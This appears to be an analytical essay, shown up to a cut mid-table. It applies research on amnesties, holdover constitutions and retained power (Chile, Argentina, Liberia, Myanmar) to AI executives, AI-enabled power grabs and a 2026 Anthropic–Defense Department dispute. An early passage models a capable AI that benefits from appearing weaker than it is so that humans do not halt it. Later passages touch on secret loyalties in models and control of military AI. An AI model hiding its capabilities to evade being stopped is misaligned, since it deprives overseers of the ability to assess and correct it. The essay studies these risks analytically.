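If the same reasoning holds between people, an executive should insist on his guarantees before he hands anything over, and a government that wants to be believed should put them in place while he can still refuse. But an early promise may forgive things the public doesn't yet know about. Requiring full disclosure, as South Africa did, would reduce this risk, but the executive would then have to confess while still unsure whether he can trust the government, much like Redwood Research's AI.

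Mohseni points out that laws protecting humans would need someone to enforce them after humans have lost their leverage. If another AI enforces them, humans depend on how much that AI cares about them. Mohseni also argues that even if looking after humans might cost very little in an extremely rich AI economy, the low cost gives an indifferent AI no reason to do it. The same argument applies to a government that could easily spare an old rival but would gain votes by jailing him.

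Acting in time requires knowing how strong the other side has become. In the model, if humans would halt a highly capable AI, that AI benefits from appearing weaker than it is, as long as hiding its strength takes little effort and the chance of detection is low enough. This holds even for an AI that shares human goals, if it values being allowed to continue. The secret AGI project that Kokotajlo describes would pose the same problem for a government. By the time officials learned how capable the company's systems were, the executive's chances of seizing power might already be too good for any promise to stop him.

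## Amnesties, exile deals and constitutions as guarantees

An executive who wanted a guarantee before giving up his AI system would probably ask for it in writing. Departing rulers have obtained amnesties, offers of asylum and constitutions as guarantees, and what happened to them later shows how long the protection lasted. Applying their experience to AI executives is again an inference.

### Constitutions written by the outgoing side

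Some dictators write the constitution under which their successors will govern. If it still applies after the country becomes a democracy, it is called a holdover constitution. Fearon and Francois, in *Elite-Initiated Democratization*, count 37 holdover constitutions in 77 democratic transitions between 1946 and 2004.

Albertus and Menaldo (2014), in *Dealing with Dictators*, tested whether constitutions protect the rulers who leave them behind. For each of 113 transitions between 1875 and 2004, they recorded whether the last dictator suffered exile, prison or death within a year of losing office. This happened to 5 of 54 rulers (9%) where the old constitution stayed in force and 14 of 59 (24%) where it did not. Their simplest statistical model gives the same gap of about 15 percentage points, which grows to 19 when they control for the ruler's record in international conflicts. Their 2018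 book, *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, uses somewhat different controls and reports that keeping the old constitution made punishment 25% less likely.

These results depend on very few cases. If two more of the 54 rulers had been punished, the raw gap could easily have been due to chance.

A dictator strong enough to impose a constitution may also be strong enough to escape punishment without one. Albertus and Menaldo therefore used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect the outcome only through the supposed cause. They chose the age of the country's state institutions and whether the dictatorship had an effective legislature. Both make it easier to impose a lasting constitution, and they argue that neither affects punishment in any other way. They also argue that a dictator's personal strength is a poor explanation for who escapes punishment. Ferdinand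 Marcos of the Philippines was a powerful dictator who left no constitution in force and ended up in exile. B. J. Habibie of Indonesia was weak, but the old constitution stayed in force and he was safe.

The instrumental-variable estimates support the direction of the effect, but their size is hard to believe. The raw gap in punishment rates is probably a better guide to how large the effect is. The main estimate is that the chance of punishment falls by 91 percentage points, although only 23% of the rulers in that wider sample were punished. In a narrower sample the estimated fall is more than 100 points, which is impossible. The estimates may be too large because long-established states with working legislatures treat former rulers more gently anyway, perhaps thanks to steadier courts.

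The one-year limit matters more for anyone who wants a lifelong promise. Pinochet counts as unpunished because he had not been punished by March 1991. The 2018 book does follow rulers until they died, and those with holdover constitutions lived longer. Albertus and Menaldo give the difference as 5.1%, but their coefficient, 0.512 on the logarithm of years, implies a difference closer to two-thirds.

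They also looked at how such a constitution might protect people, using data on democracies since the Second World War:

- Proportional representation, which helps small conservative parties win seats, was 22 percentage points more likely.
- A right-wing party was 15 points more likely to hold the executive.
- The armed forces were about a third larger.
- Voters were 34 points less likely to elect both their local executive and their local council directly, which makes it easier for powerful families and firms to control local politics.

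In Bulgaria, for example, the former communists held only 44% of the seats in parliament but persuaded the government to drop corruption charges against their former leader, Andrey Lukanov. Albertus and Menaldo did not test whether rulers were safer where, say, the army was larger, so the mechanisms are less certain than the overall result.

### Why these constitutions last, and when they stop

Albertus and Menaldo give four reasons why elected politicians often leave in place a constitution their opponents wrote. Building a coalition large enough to replace it is slow and difficult. The army and the old elite can treat any breach of the text as a signal to resist together, much as citizens do in Weingast's theory. A government that ignores an immunity clause also makes it easier for others to ignore laws it cares about. Finally, the old elite can use its early advantages to gain more, by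 redrawing electoral districts or paying for friendly parties and newspapers.

The protection weakens over time. Albertus and Menaldo followed 80 inherited constitutions between 1800 and 2006, and democracies later changed 50 of them. The rate of change rose by 156% after the old dictator died, which they attribute to his supporters losing the leader they rallied around. An engineer of 35 who relied on the same guarantee as a chief executive of 70 might therefore lose it in middle age, once the executive died.

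An AI executive is unlikely to write a national constitution, but the leaders of a government AI project might write the charter of whatever body takes over their systems. They could reserve seats for themselves or require a large majority to open an investigation. Such a charter would have the same drawback as a holdover constitution, which protects old rulers by giving their side more power than its votes would earn.

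### Chile

Pinochet had more layers of protection than almost any other departing ruler. In April 1978 his government decreed an amnesty for crimes committed between the coup of 11 September 1973 and 10 March 1978. At least 2,269 of the junta's victims, or 82%, date from that period, according to Human Rights Watch's *Discreet Path to Justice?* (2003). The decree also freed several hundred political prisoners, according to Amnesty International's *The Incompatibility of Chilean Decree Law Nº2191 of 1978 with International Law* (2001). After pressure from the United States, the government excluded the 1976 car bombing in Washington that killed Orlando Letelier, an exiled Chilean minister, and his colleague Ronni Moffitt.

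The 1980 constitution added political protection. Voters approved it in a plebiscite that the military ran under a state of emergency. The constitution reserved more than a quarter of the Senate for unelected members, gave former presidents a seat for life, and stopped an elected president from dismissing the military commanders without the consent of a council on which they sat. Amending it required large majorities in both chambers.

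In 1988, 55% of voters refused Pinochet another term. Before he left, his government changed the electoral system so that every district elected two members. The leading list won both seats only if it got more than twice as many votes as the next, so the right could take half the seats with little more than a third of the vote. Albertus and Menaldo report that in 1989 it won 40% of the seats in the lower chamber with 34% of the vote.

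Pinochet handed over the presidency in March 1990 but commanded the army until March 1998, when he became a senator for life. According to FindLaw, he had packed the Supreme Court, and the army's occasional shows of force made the civilian government less keen on trials. Judges usually applied the amnesty to cases from before March 1978 or passed them to military courts, which applied it. By October 1998, Chilean courts had solved only one of the thousands of crimes from the amnesty period, the Washington bombing, which the decree had excluded.

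Pinochet was recovering from surgery in a private London clinic when British police arrested him on 16 October 1998 at the request of a Spanish judge, Baltasar Garzón (*The Pinochet Case*, 2000). He spent seventeen months under house arrest while four countries sought his extradition (Human Rights Watch, 2000), and Britain then sent him home on medical grounds.

By then the amnesty was failing. In June 1999 the Chilean Supreme Court had let kidnapping charges against a general and four other officers go ahead. Judges reasoned that a kidnapping continues for as long as the victim is missing, so it did not end before the amnesty's cut-off date. By March 2000 Pinochet's appointees had become a minority among the judges. That June an appeals court voted 13 to 9 to remove his immunity as a senator, according to Amnesty International. The Supreme Court agreed in August by 14 votes to 6, PBS's *Pinochet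 Stripped of Immunity* (2000) reported.

Congress had meanwhile created a separate immunity for former presidents, which Human Rights Watch describes as encouragement for Pinochet to leave the Senate, but courts could remove that too. In the end, his health kept him from trial. Judges suspended his case in 2001 because he had dementia, and the Supreme Court upheld the suspension a year later. Judges eventually changed their minds, and JURIST's *Chile high court allows Pinochet ‘Caravan of Death’ case to proceed* (2006) reported that he could face trial over the killing of two bodyguards of Salvador Allende, the president he had overthrown. He died that December, aged 91, without a conviction.

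Pinochet's guarantees therefore gave him most of the protection he needed, but they gave some of his subordinates less. Manuel Contreras, who had run the secret police, died in custody in 2015 with prison sentences totaling more than 500 years. Most of the regime's top officials fared better. The heaviest sentence that Albertus and Menaldo list for one of them is four years, for helping to hide Pinochet's money.

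Chile's amnesty lost its force without being repealed. Human Rights Watch's *Pinochet in Chile* explains that repeal would not have been enough because the law could not take away an amnesty retroactively, so Congress would have had to declare the decree void from the start. Global Issues' *Chile's Amnesty Law keeps Pinochet's legacy alive* (2015) reports that the decree was still valid law but courts no longer applied it. An executive who read only the text of such a guarantee would miss the risk that courts might stop applying it.

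Once Pinochet's opponents had held the presidency long enough, they began to fill some of the seats reserved for unelected senators with their own people. Albertus and Menaldo argue that this is why the right agreed to abolish those seats in 2005.

Protection can also come back when voters change the government. José Antonio Kast, a right-wing politician, became president of Chile in March 2026. Del Valle (*Kast ante los indultos*, 2026) counted more than 100 pardon requests, mostly connected with the events of 1973, and reported that 59% of the public opposed granting them. In October, The Rio Times (*Punta Peuco Prison Chile Human Rights Crimes Controversy*, 2026) reported that the justice minister had shortened two sentences at the prison that holds many of the dictatorship's convicted officers. The minister said the law required him to grant such reductions, according to El Financiero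 (*Gobierno de Kast rebajó penas a presos por violaciones de derechos humanos*).

### Argentina

Argentina's generals left power from a much weaker position. They had lost the Falklands War to Britain in 1982, and they left no constitution of their own, since the country returned to the one from 1853. They granted themselves an amnesty in September 1983, but the newly elected Congress annulled it three months later. In 1985 a court sentenced Jorge Videla, the junta's first leader, to life in prison.

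Lower-ranking officers then began to fear trials. In December 1986 Congress passed the Full Stop law, which gave prosecutors 60 days to bring new charges. Judges hurried to charge hundreds of officers before the deadline instead of winding the cases down. The following April, soldiers under Aldo Rico occupied an army base near Buenos Aires and demanded an end to the trials. In June, Congress passed the Due Obedience law, which presumed that lower-ranking officers had only followed orders. President Menem pardoned Videla in December 1990.

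The laws did not cover the theft of children, and this gap eventually helped to end them. Officers had taken babies from imprisoned women and given them to other families, and in 1998 a judge had Videla arrested for his part. In 2001 another judge, who was trying two former policemen over a stolen child, pointed out that the law let him punish them for taking the girl but not for what they had done to her parents. He declared both laws invalid. Congress annulled them in 2003, and in 2005 the Supreme Court upheld their removal, relying partly on the *Barrios Altos* judgment against Peru's amnesty. Courts have since convicted more than a thousand people, and Videla died in prison in 2013.

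Argentina and Chile fit Albertus and Menaldo's argument, since only Chile's military regime left its own constitution in force, and only its leader stayed out of prison. But Argentina's army, unlike Chile's, had lost a war, and this alone might explain much of the difference.

### Charles Taylor's asylum in Nigeria

Charles Taylor became president of Liberia in 1997 after leading a rebellion. In June 2003, as other rebels closed in on the capital, a UN-backed court in neighbouring Sierra Leone revealed that it had charged him with war crimes for supporting rebels there. Nigeria's president, Olusegun Obasanjo, offered him asylum. Taylor resigned on 11 August and flew to Nigeria, and a week later the warring sides in Liberia signed a peace agreement.

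Obasanjo resisted demands to give Taylor up, but said he would respond to a request from an elected Liberian government. Ellen Johnson Sirleaf won Liberia's next presidential election and, under pressure from the United States, made the request in March 2006. Nigeria announced that Liberia was free to collect him. Taylor then disappeared from his villa, but Nigerian police caught him near the Cameroon border. In 2012 the court sentenced him to 50 years in prison.

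Taylor's asylum may well have saved many lives by getting him out of Liberia, but it may also have made later offers less believable. Muammar Gaddafi, who turned down offers of sanctuary in 2011, had known Taylor for decades and could see what had happened to him.

| Guarantee | Whom it protected | How long it held | Who ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile's amnesty decree, 1978 | Officers accused over disappearances | About 21 years | Chile's Supreme Court, by interpreting it narrowly |
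| Pinochet's positions in the army and Senate | Pinochet, after he left the presidency in 1990 | 8½ years abroad, 10 at home | A Spanish judge and British police, then Chile's Supreme Court |
| Argentina's self-amnesty, 1983 | The junta and its forces | 3 months | The new Congress |
| Argentina's Due Obedience law, 1987 | Lower-ranking officers | About 16 years | Congress, with the Supreme Court's later approval |
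| Menem's pardon, 1990 | Videla | About 7½ years | A judge, over crimes he treated as outside it |
| Nigerian asylum, 2003 | Taylor | 2 years and 7 months | Nigeria, at Liberia's request |

Obasanjo is the only person in the table who gave up a rival he had promised to protect. In the other cases, later politicians or judges ended the protection, and even an honest promiser could not have stopped them. None of these guarantees lasted the 40 years that a 45-year-old might want. But 20 years may be enough for a 70-year-old, and a ruler facing defeat may accept much less.

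### Why the International Criminal Court makes amnesties harder to promise

A domestic amnesty does not bind the International Criminal Court, which can take up genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity when the country concerned is unwilling or unable to prosecute them. A country that has promised not to prosecute may look unwilling. There is no time limit for prosecuting these crimes. The UN Security Council can ask the court to hold off for a year, but must vote again for each further year.

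Leaving the court does not remove the risk of prosecution either. The Philippines withdrew in 2019 under President Rodrigo Duterte. In March 2025, after he had fallen out with his successor, police arrested him in Manila and sent him to The Hague over killings from before the withdrawal.

In the earlier example, the executive retires if he thinks a promise has at least a 50% chance of being kept. If he is 90% sure that his own government and its successors will keep it, he will still retire as long as he thinks the chance of a foreign or international prosecution is below about 44%. Above that, he will not retire, even if his government is honest.

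Albertus and Menaldo expected constitutions to keep their value as insurance. They argued that rulers of countries outside the ICC face prosecution only if the Security Council refers them, and that its permanent members may prefer to keep leniency as something to offer in negotiations. Their example was Myanmar, whose generals were then giving up some of their power. But the generals took full control again in 2021, and in 2024 the court's prosecutor requested a warrant for their leader without any referral, which was possible because many of the victims had fled to Bangladesh, an ICC member.

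The ICC is a remote threat to most AI leaders, though it could matter to someone who used AI-controlled weapons against civilians while seizing power. The United States is not a member, and a 2002 American law authorises the president to use "all means necessary" to free officials whom the court detains. A leader who had committed a more ordinary offence would have more to fear from courts at home.

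### What American law could promise an AI leader

The simplest promise an American president can make is a pardon, which covers federal crimes. A president can grant one before any charge, as Gerald Ford did in 1974 when he pardoned Richard Nixon for every federal offence Nixon might have committed as president. A president can also attach conditions, and so could require an AI executive to hand over his system and disclose any hidden loyalties first. Pardons are unusually durable, because lawyers generally agree that a later president cannot revoke one once the recipient has it. A successor can still dispute whether a pardon was valid. In March 2025 Donald Trump declared some of Joe Biden's pardons void because, he said, a machine had signed them. A recipient might have to spend years in court to win such a dispute.

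The biggest gap in a presidential pardon is that it doesn't cover state crimes. Trump pardoned his former adviser Steve Bannon in January 2021 over federal charges that he had defrauded donors to a border wall. Twenty months later, New York prosecutors charged Bannon over the same fundraising, and he pleaded guilty in 2025. A pardon also doesn't stop private lawsuits. Because the executive could still face state charges, he could refuse to answer questions to avoid incriminating himself. A government that wanted a full account of what he had built would need the relevant states to join the deal.

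Pardons can also encourage the power grabs they are meant to prevent. A president cannot pardon a crime before it is committed, but he can promise accomplices a pardon afterwards. Since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. United States* (2024), courts cannot try a former president for using the pardon power. If a president asked an AI executive to help with a coup, and the executive expected it to succeed, the executive would find the president's offer more believable than one from the president's opponents.

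An act of Congress could cover more. In 2008 Congress passed an act protecting telephone companies that had helped the government wiretap people without warrants. Courts dismissed dozens of lawsuits against them after the attorney general certified that the companies met the law's terms. The act also stopped states from investigating or penalising the companies for their help. Congress could probably protect AI executives from state prosecutors and private claimants in a similar way, if it could persuade the public to accept it.

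A later Congress could repeal such a law, but repeal might not expose the executive to prison. The Constitution forbids retroactive criminal punishment, and in *Stogner v. California* (2003) the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a state could not revive a prosecution after its time limit had run out. The same reasoning would probably protect someone to whom Congress had granted an amnesty, although the one-vote majority makes that protection less secure. Congress has much more freedom to make people pay damages for past conduct than to punish them criminally for it.

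Prosecutors can also promise in writing not to bring charges. Such agreements are quick and private, but they may bind only the office that signs them. In 2007 federal prosecutors in Florida promised not to charge possible accomplices of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Prosecutors in New York later charged Ghislaine Maxwell, and an appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Florida agreement did not bind them. Courts may also enforce a promise too late to prevent punishment. After a Pennsylvania prosecutor said he would not charge Bill Cosby, Cosby gave evidence in a lawsuit. A later prosecutor used that evidence against him, and Cosby spent nearly three years in prison before the state's highest court threw out his conviction.

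An ordinary government contract can guarantee someone money, but it can't guarantee that he will stay out of prison. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the government owed damages to savings banks after Congress changed rules that regulators had promised to apply to them. The government could likewise agree to pay an executive's legal bills, or to compensate him if Congress took away his protection. Officials have less need for such a contract, because federal law usually makes the government the defendant when someone sues a federal employee for negligence at work.

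| Instrument | What it could promise | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential pardon | No federal prosecution for past acts, whoever is president later | State prosecution, civil suits, foreign courts |
| Act of Congress | No federal prosecution, and probably no state prosecution or civil suits | Repeal, especially for civil suits; foreign courts |
| Agreement with prosecutors | No charges from the office that signs | Other prosecutors, civil suits, foreign courts |
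| Government contract | Payment of legal costs and damages | Prosecution anywhere |

An executive with good lawyers would ask for several of these guarantees together. Congress could bar state charges and lawsuits, the president could add a pardon that no later Congress can repeal, and a contract could cover his costs. He would still risk arrest when travelling abroad, as Pinochet was arrested in London. If a foreign court sought his extradition while he was in the United States, the secretary of state would make the final decision, and each new administration appoints its own secretary.

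The executive might also be prosecuted for acts that continued after the guarantee took effect. Chilean judges got around the amnesty by treating disappearances as ongoing crimes. American prosecutors could make a similar argument about a conspiracy to hide a dangerous test result if the conspirators kept hiding it after the pardon, or about a secret loyalty that was still active in a deployed model. The executive's safest course would be to disclose everything before the pardon took effect, which is also what the public would most want.

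## Power kept by the losing side as a guarantee

A pardon or an act of Congress protects an AI executive only as long as later officials and judges respect it. He would depend on them less if he kept something the government could not take without a damaging fight. Such power can be an army, a source of income or any other asset the losing side still controls.

Fearon and Francois (2026), in *A Theory of Elite-Initiated Democratization, Illustrated With the Case of Myanmar*, argue that outgoing rulers need to keep some power because written guarantees do not protect them. Using Albertus and Menaldo's data, they count 39 of 80 democratic transitions since 1945 in which the new democracy inherited its constitution from the old regime. Such a constitution may give the old elite a veto, but a newly elected government could declare it illegitimate because dictators imposed it.

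Sutter's answer was that the army would then intervene. Fearon and Francois object that he assumed a new government must either keep the whole bargain or break all of it. A real government can take a little at a time and stop just short of provoking the army to act.

### Why the threat of a coup is not enough

The model has two players, the military and the opposition. In each period the state produces income and policy benefits, and whoever governs divides them. The military starts in power and decides whether to hand it over. If the military stays, it keeps everything, but a revolution might remove it for good and permanently shrink what the state produces. Both sides could gain from a handover that ended this risk.

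After a full handover, the opposition governs and offers the military a share in each period. The military either accepts or attempts a coup, so the opposition has no reason to offer more than a coup would be worth to the military. Once out of office, the military is less likely to regain power than it was to keep power while in office, so a coup is worth less to it than the dictatorship it gave up. The military foresees this and never makes a full handover, even if leaving office would weaken it only slightly.

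An example with invented numbers illustrates what retained power changes. Suppose each period counts for 90% as much as the one before, so receiving everything forever is worth 10. A dictatorship has a 10% chance of falling to a revolution in each period, and a revolution would halve what the state produces. After a handover, a coup would have a 72% chance of succeeding, and the military has a 5% chance in each period of permanently losing the ability to attempt one.

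| Outcome | Military | Opposition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military stays in power | 4.74 | 2.63 | 7.37 |
| Full handover | 3.79 | 6.21 | 10 |
| Handover, but military keeps 80% of the income | 5.49 | 4.51 | 10 |

In the last case, the opposition can pass laws about the military's income but can collect the money only by forcing a confrontation. A confrontation would also be worth 4.51 to the opposition, so it gains nothing by starting one. Retained power works by changing who has to start the fight. After a full handover, the government can cut the military's share, and the military must attack to get it back. If the military controls the income directly, the government must attack to take it.

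The share is as high as 80% because the military makes the proposal in the model and takes as much as the opposition will tolerate. The military would have settled for 69%. It also knows that the arrangement is temporary. Once it can no longer threaten a coup, which in this example happens after 20 periods on average, the government takes everything and democracy is secure.

The military will refuse to hand over power if it expects a chance above about 12% per period, in this case, of losing its ability to threaten a coup. It will also refuse if leaving office would weaken it so much that the opposition would rather fight than leave it a large enough share.

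The arrangement can also end in a return to dictatorship. Suppose both sides learn from an election result that the military will soon be unable to attempt a coup. The military then attacks, because a coup now is worth 3.79 to it and waiting is worth nothing. Fearon and Francois note that a large immediate payment could sometimes prevent this, but a promise of later payments could not, because the government would have no reason to keep it.

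Foreign aid and investment help only if the military keeps its own share of the economy, so that it gains from them too. After a full handover, the government could take all the aid and still pay the military no more than a coup is worth. If aid made the total 20% larger in the example, the military could tolerate up to a 17% chance per period of losing its ability to threaten a coup. The aid has to stop if there is a coup, or the military could seize power and keep the benefits.

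Fearon and Francois explain why rulers would choose to democratise, but many rulers may never have made that choice. *Democracy by Mistake* (2020) examines all democratisations since 1800 and concludes that deliberate choice can explain at most about a third of them. In the others, rulers seem to have lost power through mistakes they made while trying to keep it. An old regime's constitution may therefore remain in force after a transition the regime never intended.

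### Myanmar

Myanmar's generals planned their transition. In 2003, after four decades of military rule, they announced a seven-step "road map" to democracy, and in 2008 they held a stage-managed referendum on a constitution they had drafted. The constitution reserved a quarter of the seats in parliament for the military, enough to block any amendment, and gave the military the ministries of defence, home affairs and border affairs. It also barred Aung San Suu Kyi, the leader of the main opposition party, the National League for Democracy (NLD), from becoming president because she had close relatives with foreign citizenship.

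The generals did not face a growing protest movement at the time. Fearon and Francois think the generals wanted an end to sanctions, more foreign investment and less dependence on China, and may also have feared a violent uprising in the long run. Aid and investment rose sharply after the NLD took part in the 2012 by-elections and won 43 of the 45 seats.

In November 2015 the NLD won about three-quarters of the elected seats. Ko Ni, a lawyer who advised Aung San Suu Kyi, then found a way around the ban. Parliament created the post of State Counsellor, above the president, and gave it to her. The military protested and hinted at a coup but gave in. In January 2017 a gunman killed Ko Ni, who was working on a new constitution, at Yangon airport.

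A written constitution that failed so quickly could not have been what reassured the generals. Fearon and Francois point to three things the military still controlled:

- *Local administration.* A department of the home affairs ministry staffed and ran government in the townships, so the military could obstruct policies that parliament had passed.
- *Natural resources.* Entities with military connections controlled the jade trade in areas of armed conflict. The campaign group Global Witness estimated jade production in 2014 at $31 billion, about half of the country's official GDP.
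- *Large companies.* Generals' families and friends ran much of the business sector, including two huge conglomerates, and foreign investors needed them as partners.

The constitution may still have been useful as a record of the deal. In slides for an earlier version of their paper *A Theory of Elite-Initiated Democratization*, Fearon and Francois (2020) suggest that written rules help settle grey areas, such as which acts by one side would entitle the other to declare the transition over.

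The NLD gradually reduced the military's share of power. In 2018 the department that ran the townships moved to civilian control, at least on paper. In January 2020 the NLD proposed 114 constitutional amendments to limit the military's role, and the military blocked all of them. The NLD's economic advisers were also planning reforms that would weaken the conglomerates.

That November the NLD won by an even larger margin than in 2015, including in places where many voters were soldiers. Fearon and Francois think this was the sign of fading power that triggers a coup in their model. On 1 February 2021, the day the new parliament was due to meet, the military arrested Aung San Suu Kyi and took over. David Mathieson, an analyst they quote, said the generals thought her new mandate threatened "our economic power and our constitutional power, and our immunity from prosecution".

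Personal ambition may also have mattered. Min Aung Hlaing, the commander who led the coup, was due to retire that July and reportedly wanted to be president, but the election had made that impossible. He had also directed the army's 2017 campaign against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, so he had more to fear from a court than most of his colleagues.

The coup led to a civil war that has killed about 100,000 people, according to Reuters' *Myanmar’s Min Aung Hlaing criticises ASEAN, sets out government agenda* (2026). Min Aung Hlaing became president in April 2026 after an election the military had engineered. Myanmar Now's *Myanmar’s Min Aung Hlaing remains barred from ASEAN summit despite assuming presidency* (2026) reported in November that ASEAN still would not invite him to its summit. The generals let an elected government govern for about five years because they had kept some power,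 and they were able to use that power to remove it.

### What the losing side could keep in a struggle over AI

Fearon and Francois do not discuss AI, so applying their argument to it is an inference. A company, agency or state that lost a struggle over advanced AI would need an asset that still protected it after further AI progress. Everyone else would want to know whether the loser could use that asset to help it seize power.

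| What the loser keeps | Does it still protect after AI progress? | Could it help a power grab? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own data centres | Only if they grow as fast as everyone else's | Yes, if they can run powerful models without supervision |
| Rented access to frontier models | No, because others can cut it off | Somewhat, though the provider can monitor it |
| A stored copy of a frontier model | For a while | Yes, unless the hardware limits its use |
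| A veto over military AI | As long as the armed forces cannot work around it | Yes, by paralysing them during a coup |

Durability is a serious problem for most of these assets. In the example above, the military handed over power only if it could expect its threat to last at least eight periods on average. If a period is a year, few advantages in AI would last long enough. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. Many organisations may soon be able to build a model that only a few can build today.

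A data centre also loses value as a guarantee if its owner stops expanding it. If a state starts with 20% of the world's computing power and adds none while everyone else doubles theirs each year, its share falls to 3% after three years.

A company has the further problem that its data centres are usually on the government's territory. Myanmar's army could defend its jade mines, but a company could not stop the police from occupying its data centres or a utility from cutting off their electricity. Its computing capacity would protect it only if the government depended on that capacity, for example because hospitals and the armed forces ran their systems there.

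An agency could try to keep its staff in important posts, as Myanmar's military did in the townships. Aung San Suu Kyi's government needed those officials to run the country. A government with capable AI could replace officials who obstructed it, so this leverage might disappear just when the agency needed it.

Access to someone else's AI model is closer to a promise than to power the losing side keeps, because the provider or its government can cut it off. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it turned the models off for everyone. The department exempted some "trusted partners" two weeks later, and international access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July. As Woodward and Rogoyski point out, customers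 in allied countries lost access without warning and usually had no contractual remedy.

One comparison is with satellite navigation. The United States could deny other countries its GPS signal in a crisis, and that possibility was enough to make Europe, Russia and China spend tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Even close allies wanted a system that the United States could not switch off.

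Woodward and Rogoyski advise states to keep copies of lawfully obtained models and enough computing capacity to run them. But they describe an older or weaker model as "a floor, not parity". In July 2026 British and American government testers had Kimi K3, then a new Chinese model with downloadable weights, try to exploit 41 recent flaws in browser software. It never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice, whereas the best closed models did so on about 20. A state defending itself with a weaker model could be in trouble even if that model seemed similar to the best ones at everyday work.

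A stored copy would be less dangerous if its holder could use it but not alter it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes special chips that would give a rival state "irrevocable private black box access" to the leading state's model. The rival could run the model in private but could not copy it or remove its safeguards. This would protect the rival from being suddenly cut off, but it would not oblige the leader to share the next model, so the rival would again depend on a promise after each advance.

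A veto over military AI could help its holder seize power, even though it looks safer because the holder can only stop things. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, observe that if a country's military is largely AI-based, whoever controls the AI systems effectively controls the country. An executive who could block the army's AI in an emergency could keep the army from acting, as Davidson's plotters require, and would then need only an ally with a few machines.

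### How much power is too much

An asset strong enough to guarantee a promise to the losing side may also let that side overturn the settlement. Paine (2024), in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, finds the same dilemma when a dictator shares power with his opponents. Troops or cabinet posts help them defend what he has conceded, but also make it easier for them to overthrow him. He may therefore prefer to fight them while he is still stronger. In Chad, a 1979 agreement divided the presidency, vice presidency and defence ministry among three warring parties. The defence minister turned his troops on the government and had won by 1982.

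The safe range can be narrow. Suppose the executive from the earlier example retires but keeps an asset that protects him only because he could use it to try to seize power.

If the government breaks its promise, the loser will fight only if his chance of success is above 40%. Below that he would rather go to prison, and the government knows it, so the asset does not protect him. Above 60%, he will seize power even if the government keeps its promise. The asset therefore keeps the peace only if his chance of success stays between 40% and 60%. A worse punishment would widen this range, because he would be willing to fight at lower odds.

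Nobody could measure his chances that precisely, and a single new model might change them by more than 20 percentage points. Even the expectation of a change could be enough to make him act. Suppose his chance is 50%, but he learns that the government's next AI system will make his asset useless. If he expects prison after that, he will try now, while his chance is still above 40%. Myanmar's generals may have reasoned in much the same way after the 2020 election. To avoid provoking him, the government would have to convince him that its new system would not leave him defenceless, or offer him enough immediately to make waiting worthwhile.

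A safer asset would let the loser harm the government without helping him to rule. If the government would gain 10 from putting him on trial but lose 30 if he retaliated, it would do better to leave him alone. He would need someone outside prison who could carry out the threat, and the loss would have to stay large as the government grew richer.

Aarne and Petrie describe an arrangement of this kind between states, in which each bloc could disable much of the others' AI computing power. They do not expect states to do this regularly, but the ability would give states that had fallen behind some leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology. They add that such states may prefer to bargain early, while they still have military and economic strength, because later they could face a leader far ahead of them in technology and wealth.

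Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes dividing control further, partly to make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. Under the plan, as described in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the United States would have 52% of the votes, but major decisions would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model.

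If running the model required every part, a founder could stop the project but could not take it over. That power is closer to what a loser needs than a private data centre or a complete copy. A founder could still threaten to shut everything down unless it got its way, and a shutdown would do more damage as hospitals, banks and armies came to depend on the system. The kill switches would protect the smaller members only while the project remained the main source of advanced AI. If the United States built an equally capable system elsewhere, it could let them switch off the shared one.

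## Governments and AI companies

AI companies already have to guess what a government will do to them if they refuse it something, though no AI executive has yet had to choose between handing over a system and seizing power. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave companies some evidence.

### The terms Anthropic refused

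American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the defence department demanded new terms allowing it to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company thought that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that surveillance law predated what AI makes possible.

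The coup plotters Forethought describes would want armed machines that obey a few people, and a ruler trying to find opponents early would want mass surveillance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a January 2026 essay that democracies need firm limits on such uses to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". If he is right, a promise not to punish companies for refusing to support these uses could make power grabs harder even if it reassured no plotters.

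On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it did not, he would designate the company a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Congress created the supply chain risk label to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems. Anthropic refused two days later.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during a six-month phase-out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, and he signed the formal designation on 3 March.

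### The government's case and the company's

The department could not inspect Claude well enough to know how it would behave, and Anthropic trained every new version. A supplier that thought some lawful military uses were wrong could secretly train the next version to do them badly. This is a commitment problem with the roles reversed, because the government doubted the company's promise. Forethought's warning about secret loyalties also depends on the difficulty of inspecting a model.

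Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, added that Anthropic had expected officials to call the company in real time to ask for exceptions to its limits. He also said that one of its executives had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, though Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to it. Thayer (2026) argued the government's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objected to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

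Anthropic replied that the government was punishing it for speaking out. It sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
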